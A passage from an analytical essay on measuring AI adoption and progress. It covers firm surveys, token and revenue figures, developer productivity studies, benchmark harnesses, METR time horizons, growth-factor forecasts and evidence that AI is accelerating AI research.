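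A low price can have the same effect. In February 2025, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that did not lead the benchmarks. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers access hundreds of models. Demand for Flash soon exceeded demand for each of the rival models in the comparison, and demand for those models did not visibly fall.

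Some employers order their staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools.

Adoption also depends on trust, which can change quickly. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor's developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. Two new models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came out around then and may have contributed, but developers may also have become less cautious because their colleagues had.

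Capability can also grow without any growth in use. German government agencies must meet strict privacy and security standards, and OpenAI plans to serve them through a cloud service that complies. An agency that needs such a service can't use a new model until the service is available, however good the model is.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Even with access and permission, an organisation may need years to change how it works. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motor. Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for productivity in American factories until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains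 came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why measured productivity can fall while firms reorganize around a new technology. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI for a year. The firm produces 10% less with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls from 100 to 90. The ten employees have developed a better way of working, but accountants mostly don't record that as an investment. If the new process later lets all 100 employees produce 20% more than they did originally, measured productivity rises from 90 to 120. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the earlier, unrecorded work. On a graph, the dip and the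 later rise look like the letter J.

But in its early years, a technology that will never pay off looks the same as one that eventually will. If a firm has spent a year on AI without any effect on its profits, we can't tell from its accounts whether it is at the bottom of the J-curve or its AI doesn't work well enough.

### Counting firms and users

The best-known count of American firms that use AI comes from the Census Bureau, which for years asked whether they used it "in producing goods or services". A business that had only automated its customer service, to use an example from Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, could reasonably have answered no. On this question, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the bureau began to ask about AI "in any business function", and the share was about 18%.

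A chart that joins the two series shows AI use almost doubling in about three months, but nearly all of that jump came from the new wording of the survey question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates that the share had grown by 68% in the year to September. At that pace, it would have risen from 10% to about 11% by December.

Measured adoption depends as much on whether a survey counts firms or workers as on the question it asks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the new question and finds that 18% of firms used AI but employed 32% of workers, because large firms use it more. Surveys of individuals give a higher figure still. Allen reports that about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. If the surveys cover similar workers, at least 9% of workers used AI at firms that did not report using it.

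The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Many developers thought that coding models improved enormously over roughly the same period. A yes-or-no question about AI use could hardly have detected that improvement, because a software company that already used AI would have answered yes before and after it.

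Firms also seem to adopt AI on a schedule. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use it within six months, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) finds that use at the end of June matched that share. Firms made those plans without knowing exactly which models would come out in the meantime. This suggests that budgets and internal projects determine much of the timing, although firms may also have correctly guessed that models would improve.

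Counts of users, like counts of firms, don't measure how much each one uses AI. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in January 2026, a figure that counts a student who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who uses the chatbot all day.

Token counts do show heavier use. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Traffic to closed models from the four top American laboratories grew almost 40-fold, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

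Agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, and part of the growth comes from OpenRouter winning customers, so people did not necessarily get 109 times as much work done. Fradkin points out that OpenRouter's traffic leans towards programming and role-play and excludes ChatGPT's own apps.

In his figures, token use also grew much faster than spending. Between January and April 2025, daily tokens on OpenRouter rose about fivefold, from 50 billion to over 250 billion, while daily spending rose only from about $85,000 to just over $200,000. Fradkin used April prices throughout, so price cuts can't explain the difference. The average token became cheaper because users moved towards cheaper models.

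### What revenue measures

Revenue is better evidence of a model's usefulness than a count of users, because customers who pay for each use repeatedly decide whether the model is worth its price. The best figures come from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The last figure is 14 times that of the same period a year earlier.

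*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) has an $80.7 billion net loss in its headline. About $72 billion of that loss is an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's valuation went up, so the total is a poor measure of whether the models are worth their price. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million.

Before this filing, outsiders mostly had to rely on run rates, which scale the revenue of a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Company executives announced some of these figures, and reporters got others from unnamed sources. Much of the public discussion of OpenAI's revenue also relies on such figures. Even an accurate run rate can mislead when a company is growing fast. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, which gives a run rate of about $46 billion, but Anthropic's revenue over the twelve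 months to June was $19.7 billion. The prospectus leaves the space for run-rate revenue blank.

For a company that charges by use, revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = customers × tasks per customer × tokens per task × price per token

Better models are only one of the reasons adoption and revenue can rise. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. It also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Much of the revenue growth therefore came from existing customers, who may have given the models more tasks, or tasks that use more tokens.

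He et al. measured spending and output at one software company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, about 20-fold, while each developer's output of finished code changes rose about 1.7-fold. The company therefore spent more than ten times as much on Claude Code per change. The changes had become larger, but the growth in a supplier's revenue from this company would still have greatly overstated the growth in the company's output.

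Revenue can also depend on the decisions of a few customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* notes that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them switched to a rival, revenue would fall without any model getting worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that growth slowed in the third quarter. For the same reason, this is weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly.

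### From code to finished software

Programming gives researchers the most detailed record of what people produce with AI. Developers save their work in small batches called commits, propose groups of commits to colleagues as pull requests, and eventually publish releases that other people can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer's activity before and after the first use of an AI tool. To allow for ordinary changes in activity, they paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had not adopted the tool, and took that developer's record from exactly one year earlier, when hidden use of AI was less likely. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

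| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

When they added the effect of agents that work on their own, the cumulative gain reached 180% for commits but only 30% for releases.

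Developers often adopt a tool just as they begin a burst of work, which would make any tool seem to increase output. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. That rise is well below the agents' effect on commits. It is larger than their effect on releases, but the right comparison there is Docker's own effect on releases, which Demirer and colleagues say was also much smaller than AI's.

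They explain the shrinking gains by the human work at each stage, since someone has to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor A, output at the next grows by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ is how easily extra code can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A much better code-writing model would then hardly increase the number of releases until people changed the later stages or AI took them over.

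The data are consistent with the model but don't prove it. Agents tend to write longer code for the same job, so some of the 741% probably reflects longer code rather than a gain that could be lost later.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

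The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. Across the 802 developers in the study, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month, and their preferred estimate of the gain is 1.46 times. Even this estimate is uncertain. Averaged over all months after adoption, their simplest method gives a gain of 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI give 14% and 18%, and the 18% could be due to chance.

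The extra code piled up at the review stage, as Demirer and colleagues' model would predict. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The rate at which developers had to undo changes did not rise, but this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. It was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The company had access to the same AI tools for both, so a single figure for the tools' usefulness would not have been accurate for either group.

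### The capability overhang

Uneven results like these have two common explanations, one of which comes from the companies that sell AI. OpenAI calls it the capability overhang, meaning the tools can do much more than ordinary users ask of them. Its post *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang more broadly as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. This broader gap would remain if everybody used AI heavily but badly.

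OpenAI's main evidence is a count of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT Plus plan, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, which means they also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber. Among paying business users, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

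A sevenfold gap between heavy and typical users does not establish that typical users are missing anything. The heaviest drivers cover many times the distance of the median driver, but that doesn't mean the median driver should drive more. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI's figures show neither higher productivity nor what causes it. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, because it compares users with one another rather than with the limit of what the tools can do.

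Data from a single product have a similar problem. Cursor (2026) reports that 81% of its power users ran subagents (extra copies of the model that work on parts of a task), compared with 15% of users in the middle band. But Cursor groups users by how many tokens they use, and subagents use a lot of tokens, so part of the gap comes from how the groups are defined.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make this argument. If the models are good enough but people underuse them, the remedy is to buy more of what OpenAI sells. The report offers governments programmes for schools, health services and staff training. George Osborne, who runs the division that sells these programmes, presented the report in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, making the same case for companies. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Closing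 the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leader in AI will be the company that turns research into useful products. OpenAI's choice of measure therefore deserves more scrutiny than a disinterested researcher's would, although its commercial interest doesn't make the claim false.

The rival explanation is that people use AI lightly because it is not reliable enough for most of what they do, which fits the gap Narayanan and Kapoor describe between capability and reliability. He and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether developers today would be wrong to use AI more.

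Unreliability alone can't explain why some people get so much from the same model at the same price. Heavy users may have learned something others could learn too, or they may have work that suits AI, such as programming, where tests catch many of the mistakes. The answer to the dispute therefore depends largely on whether typical users' tasks resemble those of heavy users. OpenAI's figures don't show whether they do, because they don't compare people who do the same job.

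### New models or new products?

If unreliable models are keeping people from using AI more, use should rise when a better model replaces the old one in the same product. If the model was already good enough, use should rise when users get training, the price falls or the product improves, even if the model stays the same.

Use of a new model usually rises within weeks, but it may only replace use of an older one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin saw use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall. By contrast, the releases of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to add to total use. He cautions that such comparisons assume nothing else affected use at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter.

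Demirer and colleagues used a better test, looking only at developers who adopted a tool within three weeks of its launch so that later adopters could not affect the trend. GitHub's Copilot autocomplete kept the same underlying model from mid-2022 through the end of the year, and its effect on the commits of developers who adopted it in mid-2022 did not grow after an initial spike. For early adopters of Claude Code in 2025, the effect was stable under two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. They conclude that better models drove most of the increase and that developers' learning played a smaller part.

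The comparison supports that conclusion, but other explanations are possible. Directing an agent takes much more learning than accepting a suggested line of code, so agent users might improve with practice even if autocomplete users don't. By November, the early adopters of Claude Code also had about half a year of experience, and Anthropic had been changing the harness throughout that time. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay by someone who has programmed for almost four decades, credits the breakthrough to Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness".

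He and colleagues tried to separate the same two causes and could not. They found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, which accounted for more of the gain than the initial jump at adoption. They also estimated a jump after each of three model releases. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, which they took as a sign that their method was picking up a general upward trend.

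August 2025 was a poor choice for a fake release, though. He et al. describe it as a month without a model launch, but Demirer et al. date Opus 4.1 to August 5 and GPT-5 to August 7. Opus 4.1 was a small upgrade, so a jump that month as large as the one for Opus 4.5 still suggests a general trend, but the launches could explain part of it.

Some evidence suggests that product changes also affect adoption. Demirer and colleagues counted new users of OpenAI's Codex each week. The number jumped in early June 2025, when OpenAI gave the agent internet access, then stayed roughly stable through the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also opened Codex to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan the same day it added internet access, so the jump may reflect wider availability more than a better product. Either way, a new model was not the obvious cause. However, the count covers only first-time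 users, and existing users may have done more with each new model.

Better models and better use of them may also both contribute, with the change in use coming later. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes a study of 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Messages per user rose 44%. Developers first gave the better models more work of the same difficulty, and moved to more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple requests rose 22% and complex ones 68%.

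Cursor sells the product, and its article describes no comparison group. But if the delay is real, a study of only the first two weeks after a release would miss much of the model's effect, and a study six months later would mix that effect with the effects of other changes the companies had made.

A company such as Cursor could separate these causes with an experiment, because it chooses which models and features each customer sees. It could randomly assign teams to the four combinations of old or new model with old or new product, and offer training to half of each group. If trained teams with the old model caught up with the heavy users in similar jobs, that would be good evidence of an overhang. If only the teams with the new model improved, the old model was probably the obstacle.

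## How does the distinction change trend lines and forecasts?

Forecasters often extend a trend line into the future, which assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. Rising test scores may reflect better models, better harnesses or more inference compute per task, and these trends may not last equally long. A forecast therefore depends on which of these factors were held fixed when the scores were measured.

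### What the Epoch Capabilities Index holds fixed

To calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m,b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

C(m) is the model's capability, D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty, and α(b) is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

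A computer then finds the values that best fit the known scores. Many sets of values fit equally well, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend is not built in.

Their 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions but took other results from outside sources, which generally did not use the same harness for every model. The equation has no term for the harness, so it counts a score gain from a better harness as model capability.

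Suppose a new harness lifts a model from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 2. The model's capability would appear to rise by 0.2 units if that benchmark were the only evidence. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the gain from the harness would look like more than four months of progress. If the model also had scores on nine similar benchmarks where the harness stayed the same, the error would shrink to about two weeks. Occasional differences between harnesses therefore matter little. The trend would mislead if newer models consistently ran in better harnesses than older ones did, because part of the measured improvement would come from the harnesses.

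A single number can also hide differences between fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. A forecast about programming should start from the software engineering scores.

### Which harness METR uses

METR runs the tests for its time horizon itself, so it has more control over the harness. For each system it fits a curve that relates success to task length. One way to write such a curve is

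p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, and a harness that doubled the odds of success at every task length would double the time horizon.

METR does not use the same harness for every model. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct. Most earlier models ran in a harness called Modular, which METR adjusted slightly for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The trend therefore tracks models in suitable general-purpose harnesses of their time. This is a sensible way to measure what each model can do, but the trend also includes any improvement in METR's harnesses.

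METR could hardly have used the same harness for every model. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, has new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version. Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to how the harness handles tools.

The same update moved the tests to different software. Most new estimates stayed within the old margins of error, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6x to 6.9x a year. The tasks, the testing software and the selection of models all changed together, so the two figures alone can't show which change mattered most.

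Part of the uncertainty comes from how METR estimates a task's length, which is mostly from the people who completed it, leaving out failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the failures raised the time horizons by 28–47%, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 47% higher time horizon means models reach any given level about ten weeks sooner. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

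METR has warned that its 2026 task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who joins the old and new results in one trend line has to check whether the new tasks caused any change in slope.

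### Records set by systems

Charts of record scores often place models and systems on the same line. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents built on Gemini models, scored 48% on the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 before GPT-6 Astra came out. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the developer Johan Land scored 72.9% with a system built around other companies' models, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think beat that score within days.

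On a chart of records, Land's result and Google's look like two quick advances of the same kind. Land showed that software and extra computing could get more out of existing models. Google's result doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better model, because Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini 3 uses more inference compute.

Land's result belongs on the chart if the goal is to forecast when any system will pass 80%, but not if the goal is to measure how fast models are improving. Including it may not affect the slope. If elaborate systems always stay a few months ahead of plain models, both lines rise at the same rate, and adding the systems only makes the forecast dates earlier.

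### Multiplying the sources of growth

Instead of extending a line of scores, a forecaster can estimate how fast each cause is growing and multiply the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, combine growth of 4.5x a year in training compute, 3x in training efficiency and 3x from post-training enhancements. The last figure is Anthropic's informal estimate. They describe the total as more than 30x a year. With the more recent estimate of 5x for compute, it is

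5 × 3 × 3 = 45

If one factor stops growing, the others still multiply. The effect on a forecast is easiest to see in the time needed for a 1,000-fold increase:

| What continues | Growth per year | Time to reach 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors | 45x | 22 months |
| Compute and training efficiency | 15x | 31 months |
| Training efficiency and enhancements | 9x | 38 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's moderate scenario | 5x | 52 months |

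In the moderate scenario, training compute grows another 10,000-fold over a decade before power supplies and other limits stop it, and training efficiency grows 1,000-fold. Compute therefore grows an average of 2.5x a year and efficiency 2x a year, with nothing added for enhancements.

Forecasters can safely multiply these factors only if they measure separate gains, and the estimates often overlap. The 3x for training efficiency comes from a study that excluded post-training, so multiplying it by a factor for post-training enhancements is at least consistent. Several newer, higher estimates are based on the scores of finished models, which already include some benefits of post-training. A forecaster who multiplies a 10x estimate of this kind by another 3x for enhancements counts those benefits twice.

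Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem because it now uses so much compute. Suppose a laboratory uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the model improves as much as it would have with three times the pretraining compute. A forecaster who records both a doubling of training compute and a 3x enhancement will multiply them and get 6x, when the total gain is only 3x.

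A gain from a harness can be counted again later as a gain from the model. A harness that summarises long sessions may improve a system one year, and the next year the developer may train the model to write its own summaries, as Cursor did with Composer 2. The second system may be little better than the first, even though the change in weights seems to have produced a new gain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how quickly the combined research effort of all AI systems could grow. They multiply a 10x yearly gain in running efficiency by 2.5x more inference compute to get 25x, and then by the 3x for enhancements to get 75x. But many enhancements use more computation per answer. If a system needs ten times the computation to reason through a problem, the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies. The 75x figure therefore overstates the growth unless the 3x is measured with computation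 per answer held constant.

They also acknowledge that the factors describe only what a little more of each input adds at present, and that growth in one input can't replace the others indefinitely because the inputs depend on one another.

Their account of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 shows how imprecise such products are. Training compute grew roughly 11,000-fold. They estimate that training efficiency grew between 5x and 50x, and they get another 20x by applying Anthropic's figure of 3x a year to the 2.75 years after GPT-3. Multiplying these factors gives a total between about 1 million and 11 million, and they report a figure close to 10 million, near the top of that range.

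### A single step or a steeper slope

The growth accounting treats post-training enhancements as improving every year. Better harnesses could instead bring a one-off gain, as engineers make better use of ability that existing models already had. The trend line would then jump once and return to its old slope. For the first year or two, nobody could tell such a jump from a lasting acceleration by looking at the line.

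METR's results for GPT-5 suggest how a one-off gain could run out. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the system always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A harness that kept retrying until it recognised a correct solution would help only with the mixed third, raising the success rate from about a half to two thirds. After that, more retries wouldn't help. Better tools might make some of the remaining tasks possible, but a better model probably would too.

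Repeated comparisons also suggest that harnesses are not a lasting source of growth in the time horizon. Before the February 2026 test described earlier, METR had tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Opus 4, and had tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It saw no major improvement over its own harnesses in any of these tests. If commercial harnesses had steadily added to what models could do, their lead over METR's harnesses should have grown between April 2025 and February 2026. This evidence covers self-contained programming tasks, not games such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

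Harness gains could still recur, because each new model may have unused abilities. An old harness can hold back a new model, as happened to Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, and engineers can then improve results by updating the harness. But these gains would depend on a supply of better models, so a forecaster who expects models to stop improving should expect harness gains to fade soon afterwards.

The same question arises about the faster growth of AI capabilities since 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability scores of the best models, with the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which fell just short of the 2x threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none.

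Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* considers four measures and finds clear evidence of a speed-up in several of them, apparently linked to reasoning models. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The timing doesn't match exactly, because OpenAI released o1 about five months after the break in the trend that Ho and colleagues estimate. Still, every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

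*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that if reasoning models were a single discovery, growth in the time horizon should slow once laboratories have exploited it. It estimates this growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of laboratories' compute.

The slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities in METR's update were still growing exponentially. But the argument was about 2026 or 2027, so the slowdown could still come in 2027. Developers may instead find a new method before the old one stops producing gains. Extending the recent trend line assumes that they will keep finding new methods at about the right time.

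The time horizon may also exaggerate the speed-up because task difficulty rises unevenly with human time, a problem unrelated to models or harnesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

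A conversion formula from Ho and colleagues gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 46 for o1. Leading models therefore crossed most of the easy range between early 2023 and late 2024, which would make growth look faster in that period than before or after. The easy range can't explain the break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the index's scale does not use human time.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, however, that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Steady growth of 0.55 units a year is a straight line on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. Converted to time horizons, it is growth of about 7.6x a year, which curves steeply upward on an ordinary chart. Neither chart alone shows whether AI is "really" accelerating. A forecast about a particular task avoids some of this difficulty because the outcome does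 not depend on the scale.

### When use speeds up research

Adoption can also change the trend by paying for better models. Even a product that adds no new capability today can help pay for a larger training run next year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that more revenue means more money for compute. By Todd's count, the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in 2026.

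The growth rate could have risen without any company speeding up. Todd notes that OpenAI has grown 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. Suppose one company has $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5x every year, while another has $1 billion and grows 10x. Their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total.

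The AI Futures Project uses revenue as an input to its forecasts of advanced AI. This is reasonable if revenue helps predict how much compute companies will be able to buy. But a forecaster who treats rising revenue as evidence of better models, and then adds the effect of the compute it will buy, could count the same improvement twice.

AI also affects research directly when laboratories use it to build the next models. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

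The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

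The 1.9x does not measure AI's effect on research. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra 0.9, it could be adding as little as about 0.45 times the old pace. In September Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling, which is compatible with METR's finding because METR's interval extends down to 1.5.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR collected these estimates through informal polls and interviews, so they may be far too high. Even if they were right, a lab would not advance 12 times as fast, because experiments still need compute and staff still have to decide which ones to run.

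Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead tries to infer the effect from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but says others at METR disagree. The conclusion assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for code written by agents.

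Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts many of METR's conclusions. He says in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

Whether this acceleration will last depends partly on whether it reflects a one-time jump or a faster rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged growth. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A single jump worth 0.9 years of progress, on top of normal growth, and a lasting rate of 1.9x would both put the company 1.9 years further along after one year. After two years, the single jump would put it 2.9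 years further along, and the lasting rate 3.8 years.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, suggests the jump may have been temporary because Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of compute for that model. The analysis found no reliable compute estimates to test this. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against this explanation, although outsiders can't examine the data behind the finding.

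Faster research can lead to a self-sustaining feedback loop, but it doesn't have to. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which saved its designers some time but didn't lead to runaway progress in photocopier design. If doubling research effort doubles the performance of AI software, the improved AI can provide the next doubling, but if each round brings a smaller gain than the last, progress soon levels off. They think the loop is about as likely to accelerate as not. Epoch AI adds that millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well they can divide up a project and recombine the results.

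The loop also makes it harder to classify progress, because laboratories use AI to improve their harnesses as well as their models. Epoch AI reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. A better harness can then speed up work on the next model, so some of the improvement in that model's weights will have come from better use of the previous model.

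### From test tasks to real work

Even an accurate benchmark trend may poorly predict what AI will do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the popular charts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle internally with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to grade them.

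METR has evidence of the same weakness. In its November update, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that software can check may therefore be a poor guide to progress on choosing what to research.

The models may still be improving despite the gap between benchmarks and real work. Benchmark tasks stay the same, but employees choose what to give an AI. If they respond to a better model by handing over messier tasks of the same length, the measured success rate may hardly rise. Cursor saw developers move to more complex requests a few weeks after better models arrived. Four months is also too short to establish a trend. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of an ordinary working task,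 but it is weaker evidence of how quickly the underlying ability is growing.

Forecasts about research also depend on how well AI systems judge what to work on, not only on the length of the tasks they can complete. A system that can finish a week-long programming project may still pick the wrong project. A forecaster who expects AI to take over research at a particular time horizon needs a separate argument that judgement will improve at a similar pace.

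### How to word a forecasting question

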